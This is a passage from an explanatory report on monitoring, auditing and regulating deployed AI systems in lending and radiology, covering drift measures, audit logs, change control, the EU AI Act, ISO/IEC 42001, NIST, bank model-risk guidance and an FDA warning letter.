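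Small samples cause the opposite problem. Even without drift, chance variation produces an average index of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. For a branch that sorts 100 applications into ten bins, that average is 0.09, which is close to the first alarm level.

The index also misses several kinds of change. If one broker sends 2% of the applications and all its clients suddenly score 8% or more, the overall PSI is below 0.002, although that broker may be faking documents. Applicants who move from a 9% risk to a 25% risk stay in the same bin, so the index does not change. Most seriously, the link between data and outcome can change while the data stay the same. If mortgage rates rise, people with the same pay and debts as last year's applicants may default more often, and an index that uses only the applications would stay at zero.

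*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests recording a baseline for each model's inputs when the hospital accepts the model. A fixed baseline helps reveal gradual change. A lender, for example, that compares each month's inputs only with the previous month's could miss a slow change that adds up to a large one.

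An index based on shares cannot show that cases have stopped arriving. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms developed by its own staff, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses several statistical tests for drift, and software raises an alert for a new scanner model or a value outside the range seen before. But two of the failures it reports were simply drops to zero in weekly runs, one for an algorithm that maps nerve tracts and the other for an algorithm that outlines the prostate.

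In the first case, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the second, changes to the technical architecture had broken the route. Each algorithm normally ran about 30 times a week, so losing one would have lowered the clinic's total by only 0.3%. The team noticed because a weekly email listed a separate count for each algorithm. It repaired the first route and retired the second algorithm, since another model could do the same job.

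### When outcomes arrive months late

The lender's model predicts default within 12 months, so if a fault enters the pipeline in January, the lender will process about 200,000 more applications before it has complete outcomes for the first affected ones. Radiology has a milder form of this problem, because nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity while the scans are still coming in.

Staff can monitor a system in use with measures that do not depend on the final outcome. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes tracking whether inputs and outputs stay stable and how far predictions move from those at launch. When the correct answers arrive late, staff can first review the cases where the model is least certain.

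Another option is to track an early sign of the outcome, such as a missed first payment. Factories have long used control charts to separate ordinary variation in such a figure from a real change, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses the same approach for medical AI. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans a month and 2% of borrowers normally miss the first payment. With the usual limits of three standard errors on either side of the average, the normal range is 1.6% to 2.4%.

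If a fault raised the true rate to 2.3%, each month would have about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the upper limit, so the alarm would take nearly five months on average. Narrower limits would detect the fault sooner but raise more false alarms. Even with limits set at three standard errors, a team that watches 50 figures every week can expect about seven false alarms a year.

A lender never learns whether the applicants its system rejects would have repaid, unless it approves a random sample of them anyway. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises a similar difficulty for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find reading errors by auditing discrepancies between readers, which is impossible when only the software reads the image. The article suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the images that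 the software called normal.

### Assess-AI, a registry that compares hospitals

Hospitals often learn about faults in AI tools from informal complaints, occasional audits or incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, introduced a more systematic method in late 2024. Its Assess-AI registry measures how often an imaging tool agrees with the radiologist's report. The registry covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the skull, collapsed lungs and breast density (American College of Radiology, 2026).

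American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain the process:

1. A hospital sends the AI tool's results, the radiology reports without patients' identities, and data about the scans and the patients.
2. A language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull.
3. The registry treats that answer as a "surrogate ground truth" and compares it with the AI tool's result.
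4. The hospital sees its rate of agreement, called concordance, beside the national rate and the rates of similar hospitals.

The fee is $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and organisations new to the college's registries pay $500 to register. Uptake was small at first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining.

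*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the registry in use. Concordance dips after a scanner's software is upgraded. Staff filter the results by scanner and software version, find the association, and raise it with the IT team and the vendor. All three writers hold posts at the college, so this is an insiders' explanation of the registry, not an independent test of it.

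Concordance can hide the faults that matter most. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 head scans a month, 50 of which show bleeding, and an upgrade makes its AI tool miss many more bleeds.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | A tool that never flags anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeds caught, of 50 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Concordance | 95.7% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

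The tool now misses four times as many bleeds, but concordance has fallen by only 1.5 points, which could be chance with 1,000 scans a month. A tool that never flagged anyone would have higher concordance. The hospital can avoid being misled by this figure because the registry lets staff open the discordant cases and count misses and false alarms separately.

The surrogate truth adds its own errors. The college acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident, and says it tests its prompts and monitors their performance. If the language model misread 1% of the reports in this example, concordance would fall by about 0.9 points with no change in the AI tool. An update to the language model could therefore look like a change at every hospital at once. The radiologist may also have missed a bleed or seen the AI's result before writing the report. In either case, a mistake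 shared by the radiologist and the AI counts as agreement.

Comparisons with other hospitals also need care. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a chart that shows the national rate with its 95% confidence interval and marks the hospital's own rate with a star. This interval shows how precisely the national rate is estimated, not how much ordinary hospitals vary. If the national rate were 95%, based on 100,000 scans, the interval would extend only 0.14 percentage points either way. More than four in five hospitals with exactly average performance and 1,000 scans each would fall outside it by chance.

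The concordance dashboards update monthly, which suits slow drift. To catch broken connections, the registry also has a continuously updated report that shows whether a hospital's data are arriving. The Mayo Clinic checks for technical failures daily, looks for drift weekly and reviews each algorithm once a year. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, still lists how often to monitor as an open question.

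### Records of single decisions

The lender needs a record of what happened to each application, because statistics cannot settle a complaint about one decision. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that grades prostate biopsies, recommends recording the model version, the scanning conditions, the AI's output, the final diagnosis, and whether and why the pathologist changed it after seeing that output. Elena's record would hold the equivalents, including why the officer approved her when the model had abstained.

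One log entry can still combine several events. Suppose that an hour after Elena's loan is approved, someone changes the bank account that is to receive it, and the control layer decides to block the payment. The log shows "payment blocked", even though the message to the payment system was lost and the money went to a thief. The entry accurately recorded the decision to block the payment, but anyone reading it would think the payment had been stopped.

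Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format with four separate records for this reason.

| Record | At the lender | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | The control layer decides to block the payment | Whether the payment system received the instruction |
| Control | The control layer reports sending the instruction, and the payment system reports receiving it | Whether the payment system acted on it |
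| Execution | The payment system reports that it suppressed the payment | Whether the money stayed in the lender's account |
| Effect | Someone checks the account and finds no payment | Whether blocking the payment was right |

The Control and Execution records each contain a digest, a short code computed from the details of an action. If the lender authorised £6,000 to one account and the payment system reports paying another, the two digests differ. Each record also includes the digest of the previous record, so altering a record later breaks the chain. Deleting the last ten records would leave a chain that still looked intact. Detecting the deletion requires an independent witness to sign a statement of the chain's length and latest digest.

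A digital signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be false. A payment system with a valid key can sign a false report or fail to report an event. Abak's format never treats missing evidence as a pass. If the payment system sends no confirmation, the check returns "missing", and the summary for the whole case cannot be better than "incomplete".

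The format remains experimental, and Abak's integration exercises used synthetic data. The format also does not require a copy of the exact policy in force when a decision was made. Unless the lender stored that copy separately, an investigator two years later might judge Elena's loan by a repayment limit that did not apply at the time.

Organisations with plenty of logs may still lack the answers they need. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the assumption that a record is sufficient because it exists the "container fallacy". The benchmark contains 64 synthetic cases, built from eight kinds of record and eight ways of degrading them. For each case, a checker must decide whether the records establish facts such as who acted, under what authority, under which policy and on what basis.

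| Checker | Cases in which it claimed too much |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts the record if a trace exists | 75% |
| Accepts the record if a ledger exists | 50% |
| Examines each required fact | 0% |

The last checker was right about only 56.25% of the facts on average, so it presumably rejected many records that were good enough. A checker that rejected everything would also never claim too much. The percentages depend on how many damaged records Solozobov put into the test, so they do not estimate how often real logs fall short. His distinction is still useful. The lender could test its own logs in an afternoon by having someone who had no part in the decisions try to answer the same questions about 50 closed applications from the records alone.

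### From an alarm to an action

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which reports how a system behaves, from assurance, which Alsayed wants to govern whether the system may continue. With monitoring alone, a dashboard can show a problem for weeks while the pipeline keeps running. Published methods mostly stop at monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how engineers put responsible-AI principles into practice. The mechanisms often detected a fault or documented a step, but they rarely connected the signals from a live system to the people accountable for it and the evidence an auditor would want. Many were prototypes that nobody had evaluated in realistic use.

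According to ISACA's article, a control layer needs one point where software decides whether an action may proceed and another where the action can be blocked. Many organisations can score the risk of a request, but the work continues regardless because nothing in the live system enforces the decision.

To close the gap, the lender can write its responses down before any alarm occurs.

| Trigger | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next |
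| --- | --- | --- |
| A field is blank in more than 2% of the day's applications | Hold those applications | Data engineering |
| The share of recommended refusals moves by more than 3 points in a week | Warn the model's owner | The owner, within two working days |
| Missed first payments exceed the control limit | Send every application that scores 6% or more to a senior officer | Head of credit risk |
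| A new model version reverses more than 2% of the old version's recommendations | Roll back to the old version | Credit committee |
| The pipeline recommends a loan to a minor | Stop all recommendations | Head of lending, once engineers have found the cause |

The thresholds in the table are only illustrative, but by design software can tighten a restriction at any hour and only a named person can loosen one. A false alarm therefore causes some delay, and a restriction can be wrongly loosened only if a person also makes a mistake.

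Rolling back to the old version will not fix a fault in the data, and it does not correct the scores that the new version has already given. If the new version ran for nine days, the lender would have to use its log to find about 5,000 applications and score them again.

Stopping the system is harder still for an organisation that depends on it. The lender receives about 770 applications per working day, far more than its officers could assess unaided, so it needs a reduced service ready, perhaps one that accepts only existing customers. When the Mayo Clinic's algorithm for outlining certain arteries failed and specialists had to start from scratch, the median time to finish a case rose from 19 minutes to 44.

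Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, advises hospitals that buy a device to settle how they will detect a failure and who can take the device offline. ISACA's article finds that most organisations have not settled who owns such controls. It recommends that security staff set the objectives, platform engineers build the shared controls, and the teams behind each application connect their systems to those controls. That division would suit a bank with all three groups, but a small lender might do better to give the whole job to one person, with a deputy.

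### Which changes make old evidence invalid?

A change to the lender's model, to another part of its pipeline or to its applicants can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest valid.

| Change | Evidence the lender must renew | Evidence that may survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers retrain the model | Predicted against actual defaults, for everyone and for each group | Tests of the policy rules |
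| The committee lowers the cut-off from 8% to 7% | Forecasts of refusals; trials with officers | Accuracy of the predicted risks |
| The credit agency records missed payments differently | Input checks and all results that depend on that field | Tests of the age rule |
| Brokers begin to send applications | Accuracy of the predictions; input checks | Tests of the software |
| The screen shows different reasons | Trials with officers | Accuracy of the predictions |

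The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, as the renamed scan at the Mayo Clinic shows. A tool's use can also change while its software stays the same. Coombs and colleagues discuss pressure from other hospital departments to use an AI tool outside its approved purpose. They advise the hospital to block this or treat it as a new use, with its own acceptance tests.

Aviation has a rule for who must do the work after a change. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in aircraft certification. It distinguishes three situations:

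- **Nothing has changed.** If the tool, its requirements, its records, the level of qualification and its surroundings are all the same, the qualification stands.
- **Only the surroundings have changed.** The qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- **The tool has changed.** The applicant must qualify it again, but an analysis of the change's impact determines which parts of the earlier work need repeating.

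DO-330 covers these tools, not every approval in aviation, and Zietsman uses it only as an analogy for the documents that instruct AI systems. It still suits the lender to presume that old evidence is invalid after a change until someone shows that it still applies. If the evidence stayed valid until someone proved harm, the proof might take a year to arrive, because borrowers can take that long to default. The person who proposes the change also knows the most about it at the time.

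Under the strict default, a lender would repeat every test after every correction, which would make it slow to fix faults. Impact analysis reduces that delay, provided that people can foresee the impact. Whoever renamed the scan at the Mayo Clinic probably didn't know that an algorithm depended on the old name. An inventory of every system's inputs would help, and so would a count that drops to zero when the analysis is wrong.

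### Approving updates in advance

If the lender retrains a model every quarter, it cannot wait for a full new approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical AI an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. As Zietsman describes it, the manufacturer defines in advance which kinds of change the algorithm may undergo and which performance results would require the manufacturer to return to the regulator. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new submission for each.

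The lender's credit committee could approve a similar plan. The plan might allow engineers to retrain the model on newer loans with the same fields, but not to add a field or move the cut-off. Each new version would have to predict the default rate to within one percentage point in every score band. It would then run beside the old version for two weeks without advising on applications, and advise on 5% of them for a month after that. A version that failed any test would go to the committee. Nirujan and colleagues describe pipelines that enforce such conditions automatically, blocking any update that misses a safety threshold or whose origin nobody can verify.

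Small permitted changes can add up. Suppose the plan lets each version approve up to one percentage point fewer self-employed applicants than the version before it. After eight quarterly updates, the approval rate could be eight points lower even though every version had passed. The plan should compare each version with both its predecessor and the version the committee originally approved. It should also limit how many times engineers can attempt the same test, since a team that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck.

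### When a supplier changes the model

A supplier hosts the language model that judges applicants' explanations for missed payments, so the lender does not control its updates. The supplier could change the model overnight without changing its name. Coombs and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance when vendors must report an update, and keeping a history of versions. The lender should also ask for a fixed version that stays available after a new one comes out, so that it can roll back.

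The lender may not be notified of an update, so it can run the same 200 unpublished explanations through the model every night and compare the labels with those from its original tests. If an update changed the label on 2% of explanations, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 labels would differ. Some labels change between runs even when the model stays the same, so staff would first have to measure how often that happens and then look for an increase.

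When the comparison shows a change, the lender should treat its old tests of the labels as no longer valid. Officers can read the explanations themselves while the new model runs silently. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), the hospital platform PACS-AI also requires every model to run in silent mode, and to have a label for its current version, before it reaches clinicians' screens. The label gives the intended use, performance by subgroup, known failures and the date of the last revalidation.

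### Who checks the control layer?

The control layer is itself more software and procedure, all of which needs assurance as much as the model does. Assess-AI uses one AI model to check another. The lender's test for unfamiliar cases is a statistical model with its own error rates, and a green dashboard may make officers less watchful.

Some parts of a control layer, such as the age rule, are simple enough to prove correct formally, so the objection does not lead to an endless series of checkers. People can check the statistical parts against something outside the system, for example by reading 300 radiology reports and comparing their answers with the language model's. The lender also eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and no layer can alter that outcome.

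Checks need independence as much as tests do. If the input checks and the model both rely on the credit agency's file, an error in that file passes through both. The team under pressure to approve loans should not be able to change the limits on its own model, and the model should have no write access to its own log. AIREP has a field for declaring whether the controlled system can alter the authority that restrains it, but Abak points out that only the producer makes this declaration.

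The lender also has to decide what the pipeline does when the control layer fails. ISACA's article warns that without a defined response, the layer becomes a new point of failure. If the input checks crash, the pipeline could let every application through unchecked or hold all 770 that arrive that day. Holding loan applications for a few hours is probably better. A hospital might choose differently for sepsis alerts, because an unchecked warning may be better than none, as long as the screen shows staff that the checks are down.

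Rehearsals are the most direct evidence that the whole arrangement works. Twice a year, engineers could cut off a data feed, swap two fields in a batch of test applications and load a faulty model version into a copy of the pipeline, without warning the people on duty. They would record how long each alarm took and how long someone took to act on it. The exercise should continue until someone has paused the copy, because a team can receive an alarm within minutes and then find that nobody on duty has permission to pause the pipeline.

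## What do laws and standards require an organisation to show?

So far the lender has chosen its own claims and evidence, but regulators and standards bodies also set requirements. Some of these requirements are for evidence about a particular system, and others are for evidence about the organisation that runs it. A lender can meet one kind and fail the other.

### Who falls under the EU AI Act, and when

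The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI outright and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing, access to welfare and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists existing product laws, including those for medical devices and toys. An AI system that is one of those products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

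The lender serves only people living in the UK, so the Act does not normally reach it. If it opened a subsidiary in Ireland and used the same pipeline there, the pipeline would be high-risk because credit assessment is among the Annex III uses (National Law Review). *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act exempts Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. An officer makes every decision at the lender, but the pipeline's recommendation to refuse is meant to influence that officer. The exemption also never covers systems that profile individuals.

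The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. A few days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty to train staff in AI, which the 2026 amendments softened |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
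| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and member states were late in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time.

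Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the lender launches in Ireland in November 2027, it can run the same design for years without meeting the high-risk duties, whereas launching a month later would mean meeting them from the first day. This gives the lender a reason to rush the launch. If the model is retrained every quarter, however, a supervisor could argue that the retraining is a significant change and ends the exemption.

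### What providers and users have to show

The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. The lender built the pipeline it uses, so it is both. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is normally only a deployer. The table follows the merged text of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the deployer duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

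| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Suspend use and report if normal use may create a serious risk |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | Do the same for input data, where the deployer controls them |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep logs for at least six months | Keep logs for at least six months |
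| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, changes and responsibility | No equivalent duty |
| Monitoring in use | Follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents | Watch the system and tell the provider about problems |

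Deployers must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Before a lender first uses such a system to assess credit, it must assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. A provider decides what level is appropriate, picks the measure and declares the result. The vendor of a sepsis model could therefore choose the definition of sepsis that gives the best figure. A declared figure is useful to a buyer only if the instructions also specify the outcome, the population and when the prediction is made.

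The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for the lender, whose model predicts default within 12 months. If the lender deleted records after six months, it would no longer have the model's inputs when it learned which borrowers had defaulted. The Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose. Financial institutions keep their logs under financial-services rules instead. A sensible period for this pipeline would be the full term of the loan plus the time in which a borrower may complain.

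The Act's article on human oversight requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A warning in the training manual might satisfy the text of the Act, although training did not fully protect the doctors in the ChatGPT trials from flawed advice. The article does not require the lender to test its officers with planted errors.

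Checking a model for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

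If a provider, such as a bank, is already subject to EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions, complying with those rules counts as having most of the quality management system. The provider must still cover risk management, monitoring after launch, and reporting of serious incidents. The Irish subsidiary could therefore reuse much of what it prepares for its banking supervisor. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but their systems must meet the same requirements.

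The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template. A lender that waits until that date will have three months to write a plan, connect the data and train its staff.

### When a provider may assess itself

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of nearly all Annex III systems do this themselves, with no outside body. The lender would assess its own credit model, and Amsterdam would have assessed its own welfare model.

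Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the three steps:

1. Verify that the quality management system complies with the Act.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. Verify that the design process and the monitoring after launch match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system or its documentation, and registers the system in an EU database. It has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change at the start.

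Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that may need outside assessment. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority, must assess the system. Providers of medical devices and other Annex I products follow the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added.

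Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, object to this last arrangement. The product laws determine which products need an outside assessor, and legislators wrote many of these laws with other hazards in mind. An AI component can therefore fall outside the high-risk category because the product around it seemed harmless before it contained AI. Jacobs and colleagues also doubt whether the borrowed procedures suit risks specific to AI. Their employer accredits the outside assessors, so it has a stake in the subject, but the flaw they describe follows from the structure of the Act.

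European standards would make self-assessment less vague. If a provider complies with a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act, authorities presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, an October 2025 draft that turns the Act's quality-management duty into controls an organisation can implement and audit. The draft covers the organisation's procedures, so even full compliance would not show whether events given a 5% risk happen about 5% of the time.

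### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many organisations want a certificate to show customers before any law requires one. The best-known option is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its use of AI. The lender would define which activities the system covers, set objectives, and assess risks and effects on people. It would also choose controls from the standard's annex or justify leaving them out, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks whether the lender does this.

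A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the lender is responsible for AI and that the lender has a routine for finding and handling problems. About the credit pipeline in particular, it does not show:

- that the certificate covers the pipeline, since the lender chooses the scope;
- that the auditor examined it, since auditors work from samples;
- that its predictions are accurate or fair, since the standard sets no limits for either;
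- that the version now in use is the one whose records the auditor saw;
- that officers use the advice as the lender intended;
- that the pipeline complies with the AI Act.

Suppose the lender's procedure requires it to compare predicted and actual default rates each year, and requires a committee to review any gap above one percentage point. This year the gap is three points, and the committee records its reasons and accepts the gap until next year. An auditor may find that the lender followed the procedure as written, even though the model continues to give thousands of applicants the wrong score.

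NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certificate. It groups the work of managing risk under four headings. At the lender, "govern" would include naming the person who can stop the pipeline. "Map" would cover the statement of intended use and the people whom a wrong score could harm. "Measure" would cover default rates by score band and group, and "manage" would cover deciding what to do with the results.

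The NIST framework addresses the behaviour of a particular system more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Its suggested outcomes include demonstrating performance under conditions similar to those in which the organisation will use the system. Amsterdam's training data would have been a poor basis for that demonstration. But nobody checks whether an organisation has followed the framework, so the claim "we align with NIST" may rest on two years of measurement or a few hours of paperwork. A customer who reads that claim should ask for the measurements.

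### Banks and their models

Bank supervisors had to deal with faulty models long before most companies used models. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They identified two sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for a purpose it was not built to serve, as when the lender's pipeline scored a plumber's business loan.

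The central idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means that informed people who did not build the model look for its limits and can get it changed. They need an incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them, and enough standing in the bank that others have to respond. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer lacks that standing, even if she is a good statistician.

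Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts. At the lender they might go as follows.

1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validator asks whether the design makes sense. She would notice that the model learned only from people whom officers had approved, and ask for evidence about everyone else.
2. **Ongoing monitoring.** She checks that the software works as designed and that conditions have not changed. She might also build a simple scorecard with five inputs and investigate the applicants on whom it disagrees most with the model.
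3. **Outcomes analysis.** She compares predictions with results. If the model gave 2,000 borrowers an average risk of 5%, she expects about 100 defaults. Suppose there are 130. With independent defaults, chance would produce that many fewer than one time in 500.

A recession can make many borrowers default at once, though, so defaults are not independent. The validator would therefore check whether the simple scorecard's predictions were wrong by the same amount. If they were, the economy is a likely cause, but if only the model's predictions were wrong, the model is probably at fault. Either way, the lender has to decide whether to change its scores.

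SR 11-7 also asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those bought from vendors, because a bank cannot validate a model it doesn't know it has. An entry for the lender's risk score would list the score's purpose, owner, version, known limits and last validation, and note that it depends on the software that sorts bank transactions. If someone updates that software, the lender can use the inventory to see whom to warn.

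In April 2026 the American banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2, which keeps the main ideas, including validation and effective challenge, but excludes generative AI. So an American bank would have guidance for the risk score but not for the language model that judges excuses for missed payments, although errors in either could lead to a wrong refusal.

The UK equivalent is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the supervisor of British banks, published in 2023 and put into effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model underperforms. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

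Under SS1/23, banks should rank models by importance and complexity, so a score used in 200,000 decisions a year gets more scrutiny than a model that forecasts demand for branch staff. They should also consider applying the same controls to important rules and algorithms that are not strictly models. These would include the pipeline's 8% cut-off and 40% repayment rule, because a typing error in either could do as much harm as a bad model.

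### Medical devices, and a letter to a drug maker

Makers of medical devices usually have to satisfy an outside body before they can sell a device. In the United States, that body is the FDA. For the highest-risk devices, the maker has to provide evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. For many others, the maker can instead show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This second route is quicker, but any weakness in the evidence for the older device carries over to the new one. Some decision-support software falls outside device law, for instance if clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves. A hospital should therefore ask which route, if any, a product took before treating regulation as evidence that it works as intended.

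Once a device is on sale, inspectors can examine how the company makes it. In both device and drug factories, they look for process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process consistently produces what the specification requires. Testing a few finished items cannot replace this evidence, for the same reason that 300 loan applications handled without error cannot rule out a 1% error rate.

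The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, concerns a company that had skipped this step. Purolea made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes, so the FDA applied the rules for drugs rather than devices. The owner told inspectors that she had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA requirements. Nobody at the company had adequately reviewed these documents.

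The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed its products without validating the process. According to the FDA's letter, the owner said she had not known this was required because the AI agent never told her. The company had stopped production by the time the FDA sent the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear everything the AI produces.

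NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean that the agency opposed AI. The letter supports that reading, because it treats AI-written documents as acceptable if a competent person checks them.

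AI was also far from the only problem. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would have broken the law even with handwritten procedures. The AI seems to have given the owner confidence, because she had documents that looked compliant and did not know what was missing from them. The lender would run the same risk if it asked a chatbot to list its regulatory duties and built its assurance case around the answer.

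### The lender under each regime

In the table, the lender is a British bank that is subject to SS1/23 and also lends in Ireland. Medical device rules do not apply to loans, so the last row shows what they would require if the pipeline were a sepsis alert.

| Regime | Claim demanded | Evidence accepted | Who judges | What follows a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The pipeline meets the high-risk requirements | Technical file, test results, declared accuracy, logs, monitoring plan | The lender first; the financial supervisor can check | Correction or withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
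| ISO/IEC 42001 | The lender manages its AI systematically | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits, interviews | A certification body | Repairs, or loss of the certificate |
| NIST framework | None fixed | Whatever the lender decides to measure | The lender | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |
| SS1/23 | The lender understands and controls the risk from its models | Inventory, independent validation, predictions against outcomes | Internal validators and the board, then the PRA | Limits on the model, a plan of repairs, possibly more capital |
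| US device rules | The alert is safe and effective, or equivalent to an existing device | Performance studies, quality records, inspection | The FDA | No permission to sell; warning letter, seizure or injunction |

One well-organised assurance case could serve most of these regimes. The comparison of predicted and actual defaults belongs in the technical file for the AI Act and in the validation report for the PRA, and the ISO auditor can use it as a record. The lender should still write a separate top claim for each regime, because "we comply with SS1/23" and "this pipeline treats Irish applicants accurately" need different arguments.

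### Do the rules reward documents over behaviour?

Critics say this kind of regulation produces paperwork instead of good systems. The AI Act's self-assessment is a strong example. The provider checks its procedures, examines the documents, and checks that the two match, but no step requires anyone to run the system again. Amsterdam could have produced much of the necessary paperwork for Smart Check before the live pilot revealed the reweighted model's faults.

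Even under a demanding regime, model review can become a paperwork exercise. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit trades. The bank's own inquiry later found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The reviewers had missed this error, which halved a measure of volatility and made the trades look safer than they were. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion. The trading strategy caused the loss, and nobody can say how much a correct formula would have saved.

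Defenders of the rules can answer that documents make a system's behaviour easier to check. If a vendor has to declare that its model catches 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital can measure the rate and hold the vendor to it. Without the declaration, the vendor can say that it promised something else. The rules also contain duties that documents alone cannot satisfy. Under the AI Act, a deployer must suspend a system that presents a serious risk, and a provider must correct one that does not conform. At Purolea, FDA inspectors went beyond the documents by visiting the building and asking what the company had done.

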